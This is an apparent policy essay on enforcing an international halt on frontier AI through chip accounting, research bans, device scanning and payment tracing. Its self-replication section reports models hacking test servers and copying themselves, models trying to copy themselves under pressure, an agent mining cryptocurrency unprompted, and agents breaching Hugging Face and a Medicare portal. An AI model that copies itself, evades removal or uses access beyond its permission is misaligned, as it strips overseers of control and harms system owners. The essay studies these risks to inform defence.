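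AI models can't be tracked the way uranium can. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves a plant and ask about any difference, but when someone copies a model, nothing goes missing. The closest substitute is to track chip time. A chip has only 24 hours in a day, so if the company can account for 23 of them, at most one was available for secret work. This check is harder to follow up, because inspectors may later find lost uranium, but an hour of computing leaves only records and whatever files the company kept.

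The amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model will also fall over time, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. A gap in the accounts that inspectors could safely ignore this year might therefore be large enough to hide a dangerous training run a few years later.

### Switching chips off remotely

Chips could also enforce the rules themselves. Baker and colleagues describe chips that refuse forbidden work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. The licence requirement would also help with undeclared chips, because a smuggler could not renew a hidden chip's licence. It would do little about chips already in use unless their owners replaced them or fitted them with secure enclosures.

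A licence would have to expire before its holder could finish a banned training run. By MIRI's figures, that means less than 12 days for a group of 1,000 chips and 28 hours for a group of 10,000. With such short licences, a refusal to renew would stop or slow the chatbot at the example site within about a day. It would do the same to a hospital or an army that depended on similar chips. A hacker who blocked renewals could cause the same damage, and one who stole the licensing key could let every hidden chip run without restriction.

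Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the United States and China both had to approve each renewal, either could switch off the other's data centres by withholding approval. If both had to approve a shutdown, either could block action against its own violations. Adding other countries and deciding by majority would avoid both vetoes, but a majority could then disable the computers of any country it disliked.

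They also describe a weaker version, in which each country would license its own chips while foreign inspectors watched the issuing computers. The inspectors could count the licences issued but could not refuse any. A country could still cheat, but it would have to license its secret chips in front of the inspectors or leave them switched off.

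## Watching research, code and model files

If someone found a way to train the same model with a hundredth of the compute, 16 undeclared H100s could in a week train a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling for a training run. Chip monitoring can't prevent such a discovery, so the MIRI draft also restricts research.

### What researchers would have to stop doing

Scher and colleagues would restrict training methods that made general-purpose AI models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on decentralised training, AI chip manufacturing and faster or more efficient chip designs.

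Officials in a Research Controls division would sort this research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if they let officials review it, but would have to stop "prohibited" work. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research either. The ban would cover all these activities so that nobody could evade it by splitting a project across borders, for instance with a company in one country, its programmer in another and the chips in a third.

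Scher and colleagues want the option of extending the ban beyond today's language models to other routes to superintelligence, such as brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Some might need far less compute than current methods, in which case limiting chips would do little to stop them.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

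### Checking on researchers

Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers whose work is close to what is banned, tells them what the ban covers, and penalises those who break it. The agency would also give people a secure way to report a banned discovery they made by accident.

Other countries would want their own evidence. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. They could also track where these people work, so an engineer who left a leading AI company and then had no visible job would attract attention. Auditors from the two countries could work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories.

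An official from the researcher's own country could sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct, such as a foreign intelligence officer trying to recruit the researcher. But a researcher who knows about a secret government project is unlikely to mention it in front of that government's official.

The draft therefore also relies on whistleblowers, who could report through confidential channels. It would void any contract that forbids them to speak, protect their families, and offer them asylum abroad. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective in checking many kinds of claims, and both have plenty of precedent.

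Whistleblowing is much more likely to expose large secret projects than small ones. Suppose each member of a project has a 5% chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member reports it within a year is 99.4% for a project with 100 members and 14% for one with three. The real chance for the small team is probably lower, because three people can choose each other for loyalty.

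Even a good tip might not lead to a search. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country unless the council raises the limit. That could be enough for suspected data centres, but not for thousands of flats under suspicion, which the local police would have to deal with.

Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center began finding peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists, who might otherwise have sold their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers an assumed $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. Fewer researchers would then have a motive to join a secret project, though the money wouldn't deter those who believe in the work.

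### How many people to watch

Scher and colleagues give headcounts for several groups that enforcers might watch. The last column of the table is an illustration that assumes two officials spend a day interviewing each person twice a year. It also assumes that each official works 200 days a year, so one official can cover 50 people.

| Group | People | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 100 |
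| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 1,400 |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | 20,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | 10 million | 200,000 |

These are rough numbers. For the first, Scher and colleagues counted the 2,708 contributors credited on six recent models or model families, then nearly doubled that to allow for companies that publish no such lists. The hardware figure includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, whatever they work on, and perhaps only a few thousand of the million are crucial. The last group could be several times larger or somewhat smaller. Scher and colleagues put it in the single-digit or tens of millions, partly because 8 million people use Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

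The more people interviewers meet, the more innocent people they are likely to suspect. If they wrongly suspected 1% of the people they met, that would be 50 people if they interviewed researchers at the leading companies, but 100,000 if they interviewed everyone with basic AI skills.

The number of these groups that enforcers must cover depends on who could make a dangerous breakthrough. If making one takes experience at a leading company and a lot of compute, watching the first 5,000 people may be enough. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a team with few chips might not recognise an advance like the transformer.

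Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative kind of AI that doesn't need many chips, and that intelligence agencies might well miss them. To rule out a breakthrough of this kind, enforcers would have to watch everyone with basic AI skills, as well as some neuroscientists and mathematicians who aren't in these headcounts.

The headcounts also assume that people do the research. If AI models could do much of it, a competent programmer with a capable open-weight model might do work that now takes a team at a leading company. Nobody could then identify the dangerous researchers from their employment history.

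Still, a ban could slow research a great deal without catching everyone. Researchers build on each other's published results, and most of them want a salary and a legal career. A ban on funding and publication would take these away, and a small team working in secret would lose access to other people's ideas. The earlier calculations suggest that the ban only has to prevent most algorithmic progress. But it can't provide much assurance that no small team has made a large discovery, and monitoring chips helps least when one has.

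### Public repositories and private copies

Enforcers could control public repositories, the websites where people share code and models, much more easily than they could watch researchers. A repository could refuse banned uploads and remove banned files. Most users would then lose the easiest way to get those files, and software that depended on them would gradually fall out of use. The authorities might also be able to use the repository's records to list the people who had already downloaded a model, most of whom would have done nothing illegal at the time.

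Removing the public copy of a model doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded. Suppose a million people downloaded a model and 99.9% of them deleted it when the government asked. A thousand copies would remain, and any of their owners could supply the rest of the world again. An ordinary one-terabyte drive can hold five models of 90 billion weights each. Code is even harder to control because a new training method might be short enough to print on a few sheets of paper.

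For unreleased models, Scher and Thiergart suggest very strong security to keep the weights from leaving the data centre, and close monitoring of the data centre. This seems the most promising way to control weights, but it depends on preventing every theft, because a model that leaks even once is as hard to recall as an open-weight one.

The MIRI draft would let people keep using released models, so enforcers would not need to search for private copies. If one of these models turned out to be dangerous to run, enforcers would have to search personal devices for it.

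### Scanning personal devices

Engineers have already designed software for a similar search, called client-side scanning, in which a phone or computer checks its owner's files against a list of forbidden material. The best-known version looks for images of child sexual abuse. Child-protection organisations turn known images into short digital fingerprints, and a software update installs the list of fingerprints on each device. When a file matches, the device alerts the company that runs the service, and a person usually reviews the match. Encryption doesn't prevent the scan because the device checks the file before encrypting it or after decrypting it.

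The case for such searches is that the crimes are terrible and the existing scans on companies' servers help the police. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, report that Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearing house for child abuse material in 2021 and passed 20,038 of them to local police forces. That year, the authorities arrested or held voluntary interviews with over 6,500 people for child abuse offences and safeguarded more than 8,700 children, although nobody can say how many of these cases began with a scan. Levy and Robinson, who worked for British intelligence and cybersecurity agencies but wrote in a personal capacity, found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many situations.

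Fourteen computer security researchers reached the opposite conclusion in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They describe client-side scanning as bulk interception carried out on people's own devices. They argue that it gives the authorities a way to search everyone's private files without a warrant, and that a small change to the list or the software would let the same scanner look for something else. China's Green Dam software, which became mandatory on new PCs in 2009, was supposed to block pornography, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Programming errors in the software let any website a user visited take over the computer.

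Levy and Robinson address the worry about hidden targets by proposing that child-protection organisations in different countries agree on one list, and that independent auditors check that it contains only abuse images. Members of the public can't check it because possessing the images is illegal. A list of banned AI models would be easier to audit, since its fingerprints could be public and anyone with a copy of a model could verify them. But a verified list doesn't stop a government from ordering companies to install another one.

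Evasion is a more serious problem in searches for AI models. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly invisible changes hid 99.9% of the tested images from scanners. Levy and Robinson accept that offenders would use modified apps that don't report accurately. They argue that scanning can still protect a child whom an adult is trying to groom, because the child has no reason to disable it. This argument doesn't carry over to AI models, because someone who keeps a banned model will avoid the scanner if they can.

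The scanner would be easy to avoid. An exact fingerprint stops matching as soon as someone changes a single weight, and a little extra training changes most of them. A looser match would catch altered copies, but it would also catch legal models derived from the same original. It would be little help in enforcing MIRI's cap on post-training, because the authorities can't tell from a file how much compute someone used to alter it. Scanning software also can't find copies on an unplugged memory stick, so the authorities would eventually have to search for those physically.

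Scanning for banned research would be worse, because the software would have to interpret notes and messages. Abelson and colleagues report that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses a list of about 5,000 words to find discussions of drugs and guns. They expect that such a list, if used on everyone's devices, would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. A similar list for AI research would flag students doing machine learning homework.

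### The European dispute

The European Union has argued about scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that critics call "Chat Control". The law would have let authorities order messaging companies to scan for abuse material, even on services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read the messages. The European Parliament opposed scanning encrypted messages. In October 2025 Denmark, which was then leading the member states' negotiations, proposed dropping the mandatory orders, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

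A temporary EU rule that allowed voluntary scanning expired in April 2026, after Parliament refused by a single vote to extend it. In July the EU allowed such scanning again, until April 2028. But the new rule excludes encrypted messages, and Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that this exclusion bars client-side scanning, which the old rule had allowed.

Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary from the anoni.net community. At the start of December they still disagreed about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for new abuse images and signs of grooming as well as known images. Parliament wants searches only for known material, aimed at specific users and approved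 in advance. The Brussels Times' *End of 'Chat Control'?* (2026) reports that most member states think such limits would make the law ineffective. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reported that a sixth round of talks had not settled the question and that another was due on 8 December.

After four years, the EU has not agreed to compel scanning even for a crime that almost everyone condemns and that has identifiable victims. The same parliament would presumably be less willing to have laptops searched for a file that most owners use to write emails. A government that believed one such file could kill millions might decide differently, especially just after a disaster.

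### Earlier attempts to keep knowledge secret

Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before, and Scher and colleagues offer several American laws as precedents for a research ban.

The broadest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons secret by default until officials cleared it for publication. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the rule applies even to an idea that a private person works out without access to government files. The law also covered the production of nuclear fuel and power, but Congress loosened it in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry.

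The act is still in force, but nobody knows whether it would survive a serious challenge under the constitutional right to free speech. In its best-known test, in 1979, the government went to court over a plan by the magazine *The Progressive* to reveal the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The government then dropped the case on the grounds that a ruling would no longer make any practical difference, so the Supreme Court never decided the question. The act is therefore weak support for a research ban.

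Someone who learns how a nuclear bomb works still has to obtain plutonium or uranium, so secrecy has not been the only barrier to building one. If a better way to train AI needed only a few chips, secrecy would be the main defence, and it would have to work much better than it has had to for nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is also harder to impose on AI, because much of the know-how is already spread across private companies.

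The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid a patent applicant to disclose, publish or even use an invention that has implications for national security. Each order covers one invention, and officials have issued hundreds of them on cryptography over the decades. But the orders depend on inventors applying for patents. An order would come too late if an AI researcher had already posted a method online, and a researcher working in secret would have no reason to apply.

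Encryption software is the closest precedent for model files. Until 1996, the United States listed cryptography as a defence article, alongside weapons, and used its arms export rules to hold back its private development and use. Abelson and colleagues describe how restrictions on encryption devices stopped working once people could encrypt messages with software on an ordinary PC. Governments then tried to require back doors, hidden ways for them to decrypt messages, but most democracies had effectively given up by the end of the 1990s.

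Open-weight models are as easy to copy as encryption software, so controls on existing ones would probably fail much as controls on encryption did. Export controls could still delay the spread of new frontier models for as long as their developers kept the weights secure.

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists followed voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. AI researchers who feared their own work might accept something similar. But a ban on improving general-purpose AI would restrict scientists much more than a guideline against a few recognisable experiments.

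### Can the ban stay narrow?

Scher and colleagues defend the research ban as a necessary exception and hope to keep it relatively narrow. They write that it might have to be somewhat broad within AI but should do negligible damage in other fields. The exemption for applications is meant to protect most useful work, and with a clear list of prohibited topics, researchers would at least know what was banned.

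The same discovery often has several uses. Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to train a scan-reading model with a tenth of the usual data. The purpose is medical, so the work begins as permitted research. If the method also works for language models, it becomes what the draft is meant to stop, and the researcher may not know this until the experiment is finished. Officials could review every promising medical project in advance, which would mean monitoring a great deal of ordinary science, or they could try to contain the results afterwards, which would sometimes be too late.

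Chip research has the same problem, since a more efficient processor could run weather forecasts, games or AI training. Even AI safety research could count as banned work, because somebody who understands how a model learns may also see how to make it learn faster. Yet the halt can end only if safety research succeeds.

The proposed definitions don't settle which research would be restricted. The treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines AI so widely that its drafters call the definition "possibly too broad" and say it needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. They made it broad because a ban that named only today's methods would encourage people to invent others. The treaty's 30-day emergency power over training thresholds also applies to the boundaries of restricted research, so a researcher might start a project legally and find it banned the next day.

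Severe penalties would make a vague boundary more dangerous. The same treaty assumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and breaks its limits on training is trying to create superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If a government adopted both ideas, a programmer who broke the limits through carelessness could face the same charge as one who meant to build superintelligence. Honest researchers would probably avoid work near the boundary, so the ban would stop more work than its text prohibits.

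A narrow ban is more plausible if the political aim is modest. Officials could forbid large experiments on general-purpose models, close the laboratories that run them, and stop journals and conferences from publishing the results. This would mostly affect people who know they are working on frontier AI. It would leave gaps for small teams and for discoveries in other fields. Each time someone exploited a gap, officials would have to decide whether to widen the ban or start monitoring smaller computers.

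## Tracing and stopping running copies through accounts and payments

An unsanctioned copy is an AI system that someone builds, alters or runs without the permission the limit requires. It can operate only while a computer with enough memory is running it. If a cloud company owns the computer, running the copy also requires an account and money to pay the bill. Enforcers who can't find the model file could look for the account or the payments.

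Running copies are easier to trace through payments when the model is large. A model with 90 billion weights needs three H100s. If a cloud company charges $2 an hour for each, running one copy day and night costs about $4,300 a month. A two-gigabyte model can run on a laptop for the price of the electricity, and a copy on a hacked machine costs its operator nothing.

### Who would have to prove their identity

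Cloud companies could identify customers before renting them chips, as banks do before opening an account. The American export rule of November 2026 partly does this, but its threshold is about 750 H100s. To find a copy that needs only three H100s, cloud companies would have to identify customers who spend a few thousand dollars a month, and for smaller models, nearly everybody. That would burden students, start-ups and people who run websites their government dislikes.

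An identity check shows who opened an account but not what runs on it. A copy could use a stolen login or the account of someone who runs it willingly, and the cloud company would see what looks like an ordinary paying customer.

Governments could also register the AI agents themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties each AI system to an identified person or company. Officials could revoke an agent's authority to act, and organisations would deal only with registered agents. If a registered agent misbehaved, somebody would have to answer for it. Blycha and colleagues write that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to log in, but not who is legally responsible for it.

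Revoking a copy's registration wouldn't stop it from running, though fewer companies would be willing to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues themselves warn that unregistered, self-copying agents could cause economic instability. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list the lack of agent identity standards as a gap and point out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet.

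A website that turns away unregistered agents must be able to tell them from people. Agents can fill in forms and write emails, so the website would eventually have to ask people to prove that they are human. Depending on the design, this could end anonymous accounts. Dissidents, victims of domestic abuse and whistleblowers are among those who most need such accounts, and the MIRI draft relies on whistleblowers to find secret AI projects.

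Payment screening could work even if nobody knew where a copy was running. Ordinary money passes through banks, which must identify their customers and can freeze their accounts. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains why cryptocurrency weakens this control. Generally, nobody can freeze a balance or reverse a transfer, and addresses don't carry names. Governments still have some control over exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, companies that hold customers' keys, and stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. But users can choose an exchange in a country with lax rules, or a service that mixes many people's payments.

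AI agents have already handled cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths, which promoted a joke cryptocurrency until the amount in its wallet was worth over $1 million. Alibaba researchers found that one of their agents had started mining cryptocurrency without instructions. Since a blockchain doesn't show whether a payment comes from an agent or a person, stricter rules would apply to everyone who uses cryptocurrency, including migrants sending money home and people whose national currency is collapsing.

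None of these checks would find a copy on a hacked machine, because it can run there without an account or payments. To find it, internet providers would have to monitor the traffic of every home and office with a connection, which would produce false alarms, as any mass screening does.

### How well AI systems can copy themselves

Enforcers need to worry about copies that spread by themselves only if AI systems are able to spread this way, and test results on this have changed quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven frontier models on separate parts of the task. It shows results for the best five, which did consistently well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access.

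In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break into a test server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. These models copied an open-weight model rather than themselves because their own weights are secret. The best of the open-weight models that copied themselves succeeded in 33% of attempts and ran on a single chip.

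The test servers were easy targets, each with one simple weakness and no defences. The success rates also leave out attempts that the model refused. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15%. Refusals offer some protection when a model stays on its developer's computers, but less when its weights are open, because anyone who downloads them can try to train the refusals away.

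Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues started a model on a machine in Canada, and it spread through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In separate tests with another model, only 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third.

These tests measure ability. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when their work came under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has since added a scenario in which models face repeated threats of termination.

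A copy might not need a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices. They expect that small models could carry out the whole process of self-replication by about the end of 2026, with a doubling time of days, and that nobody could shut such a system down from one central point.

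The evidence for this is thinner than the headlines suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the only open-weight model that completed the test has 744 billion weights, far too many for a television box. The model reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but it ran elsewhere and installed a much smaller model on them. In another test, 15 real television boxes costing about $55 each ran a model together at 0.39 word-pieces a second. At that speed, an answer of 500 word-pieces takes about 21 minutes.

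Outside experts broadly accept that small self-copying models are coming. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the evaluator Chris Canal says the time to worry is around the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, sees less novelty in them. Criminals already build large networks of hijacked devices, and he thinks AI will mainly do work that people now do by hand. This seems right, but it isn't very reassuring. Kimwolf, a network found in 2025, contained more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, so many owners evidently don't notice what their devices are running.

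### How long detection took in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents give some idea of how quickly people notice when AI agents enter systems they shouldn't. One is the July attack on Hugging Face. In the other, in June, an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
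| Agents act | 9–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim learns of it | By 13 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI links it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 24 September |

The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July without knowing that its own agents were responsible. It understood on 20 July, 11 days after the first known action, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

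In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency in charge of the health portal on 10 September, and staff first looked at the message the next afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an inquiry will examine why government systems missed the intrusion.

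Under an enforced limit, detection could be slower or faster than this. It could be slower because the company that owned these agents kept records of what they did and eventually told the victims, and the operator of an unsanctioned copy would do neither. It could be faster because somebody would be searching the internet for stray agents, which nobody was doing in June.

### Removing copies faster than they multiply

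Enforcers don't have to find every copy immediately. A simple model, similar to those for epidemics, shows how quickly they do have to find them. Assume that the number of copies doubles every 30 days when nobody interferes. Each copy then produces ln 2 / 30, or about 0.023, new copies a day. If copies survive for *S* days on average, each one produces 0.023 × *S* new copies before enforcers remove it. The population shrinks when this number is below one, which means that average survival has to stay below 30 / ln 2, or about 43 days. (The limit is longer than the doubling time because the copies of copies also contribute to the doubling.)

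If enforcers kept average survival down to 30 days, the number of copies would halve about every 68 days. A single escaped copy would lead to about three copies in total, including itself, before none were left. If average survival were 60 days, 1,000 copies would instead grow to more than 10,000 within a year.

Enforcers can therefore contain the spread without detecting every copy. If they searched once a month and missed 45% of the copies each time, the population would still shrink by about a tenth every month. This is much less demanding than the near-perfect prevention that Bostrom's easy bombs would require.

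The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time, and 30 days may be too long. Zhou and Freeman speak of doubling within days. The last row of the table uses the average time per step in the demonstration by Air and colleagues, which assumes that every copy keeps finding new targets just as easily.

| Doubling time | Average survival must stay below |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 43 days |
| 7 days | 10 days |
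| 3 days | 4.3 days |
| 1 day | 35 hours |
| 54 minutes | 77 minutes |

Removing copies after 11 days, the time OpenAI took to recognise its agents in the Hugging Face attack, would be fast enough only in the first row. Removing them after 54 days, as in the Medicare case, would be too slow in every row.

Enforcers can also slow the copying. If device makers fixed enough security flaws that copies took twice as long to find each new machine, the doubling time would rise from 30 to 60 days, and the permissible survival time from 43 to 87 days. Security updates would do this without anyone reading traffic or checking identities, and they would also protect people from ordinary criminals. Cybernews reports that the Anthropic researchers recommend this kind of hardening, though they also say the world should prepare for self-copying systems that are "here to stay". For small copies on hacked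 devices, hardening seems a better first step than more surveillance.

The model tracks the number of copies but not what each one does. The agents in the July attack gained administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's timeline. An agent that could help release a dangerous virus might do irreparable harm in the same time, even if it produced less than one further copy on average. If a single copy is that dangerous, enforcers again need near-perfect prevention.

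Another simplification in the model is that all copies are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 copies, of which 990 survive for 20 days on average and ten are better hidden and survive for 60. After six months the total falls to about 40, and officials might reasonably conclude that enforcement was working. But about 32 of those 40 are the better-hidden kind, which is still multiplying. After about two years there are 1,000 copies again, nearly all of them hard to find. To prevent this, enforcers need to keep average survival below 43 days for every kind of copy, so they have to keep looking for new kinds even when the total is falling.

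Copies could also improve without any change to their weights. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes a test in which copies of a small model left notes for their successors, and the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Copies that passed on such notes could multiply faster.

### What money-laundering rules achieve

Banks already run a system much like the payment checks that enforcers would need. They identify customers, look for unusual transactions and report them to the authorities. LexisNexis, which sells screening software, estimated that complying with financial-crime rules cost about $206 billion worldwide in 2023. American firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

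In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that governments seized or froze less than 1% of it, probably around 0.2%, or about $3.2 billion. The cost and seizure estimates are from different years, but together they suggest that firms spend roughly $60 for every dollar that governments seize.

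Payment checks this weak would not stop copies from spreading. If each copy paid rent every 30 days and screeners caught 0.2% of those payments, the average copy would last about 500 payments, or more than 40 years. If the number of copies doubled every 30 days, screeners would have to catch more than half of the copies at each payment to contain them.

This comparison is probably too harsh. Seizures don't show how much crime the rules deter, and a bank's report may help convict someone whose money is already gone. Large AI models would also be easier to pick out than dirty money, because they need many hours on specialised chips, which comparatively few companies rent out. Screeners could concentrate on payments to these companies and ignore most other transactions. But this advantage disappears for small models that run on ordinary servers, because their bills look like those of any small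 website.

Money-laundering rules have also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that serve poor countries, because checking them costs more than their business is worth. If governments fined cloud companies for hosting unsanctioned copies, the companies would have a similar reason to drop small customers from countries that seemed risky.

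### Last resorts

If the ordinary checks failed and copies spread around the world, governments might consider more drastic measures. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable electronics, and releasing specialised AI systems against the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper concludes that none of the three is reliable and that all would do enormous collateral damage.

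An internet shutdown would keep copies from reaching new networks, but those already running would continue. The copies that Air and colleagues studied carried their full weights with them and needed nothing from outside to keep running. When the internet came back, they could start spreading again. A shutdown would help only if people used the time to clean infected machines. They would have to do this without online updates or remote access, while payments and hospital systems were also failing.

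A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere sends out a pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. The pulse would destroy much of what people need to survive along with the computers, but copies in shielded buildings or on other continents would be unharmed. Covering the world would take many explosions, and governments that saw the missiles coming might believe they were under attack.

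Specialised AI systems could search for copies and delete them as fast as they spread, but they would have to enter private machines all over the world, including those of owners who had refused permission. This would amount to an official computer worm. A mistake in it would affect every machine it reached, and whoever controlled it could use it to delete other things.

Governments might also lose time working out what was happening. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack, and one of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind it. According to RAND's full report, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in the game. If copies doubled every three days, there would be five times as many by the end of that week.

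Disconnecting particular machines is much less destructive than disconnecting everyone, and it has worked. Hugging Face ended the July attack by shutting the agents out of its own systems, and the rest of the internet kept running. It could do this within two days because it controlled the machines and needed nobody's permission. Copies running on machines with thousands of owners in dozens of countries would be harder to isolate. Some owners would refuse to disconnect and others would never read the request, so somebody would need the legal power to disconnect them without their consent.

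## How much central authority enforcement needs

An enforcement system needs the power to set rules, see monitoring data, order inspections of suspected sites, and use force, such as disconnecting a computer against its owner's will. A single institution could hold all four powers, or governments and agencies could divide them.

### Who would hold which power

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council sets policy and approves inspections. The United States and China would be its only initial members, though they could admit others. Under the council, a technical body keeps the chip registers and coordinates monitoring. The council appoints and can dismiss the head of this body, and either member can veto its decisions.

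An agency modelled on the IAEA would depend less on two governments. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country settles the details of inspections with the IAEA. The IAEA can call for a special inspection, as it did over North Korea's undeclared plutonium, but sanctions have come from the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

A coalition could also start without most countries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the countries controlling chips, chip factories and cloud access could hold back dangerous projects elsewhere.

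Other proposals would pool most advanced chips in a few jointly run data centres. In one version, about 30% of the member states could vote to shut down a dangerous project, so no great power could protect it. The data centres would be far from cities, so a state could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people.

Another approach needs no institution. Each great power watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to wreck any that might give a rival a decisive lead. Supporters call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Finally, one dominant power could enforce the limit by itself, which would be one way to get the strong global governance Bostrom describes.

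| Design | Sets the rules | Sees the data | Orders inspections | Uses force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | US and China jointly | Technical body, US and China | US and China jointly | Any member |
| Agency on the IAEA model | Member states, by treaty | Agency | Agency | States, with or without the Security Council |
| Chip coalition | Coalition members | Coalition members | Coalition, on its own territory | Coalition members |
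| Pooled computing | Joint institution | Joint institution and members | Joint institution | Institution, a minority of members, or one state |
| Mutual sabotage | Each power, by its threats | Each power's spies | Nobody | Each power |
| Single dominant power | That power | That power | That power | That power |

Setting the rules probably needs the most central control. If one country allowed training runs ten times larger than its neighbours did, developers would move there. Control of data is easier to divide, because several governments can hold copies of the same register. It is harder to say how much central control inspections and the use of force need.

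### One suspected violation

Suppose American intelligence believes that a warehouse in China holds 2,000 undeclared H100s. By MIRI's figures, those chips could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in about six days.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States could ask China to explain, and China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. A training run could be almost finished by then, so the United States might instead ask the council directly for a challenge inspection. Both council members would have to approve the inspection, and the article on inspections sets no deadline for their vote.

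If they agree, China must open the warehouse within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. At eight chips per server, the owners would have to smuggle out 250 servers, which would be very hard. But they could take just minutes to erase their files or send a finished model elsewhere over the internet.

If the inspectors find the chips, the council can require extra monitoring, make China give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to seizing chips and bombing data centres. All these decisions also need China's vote.

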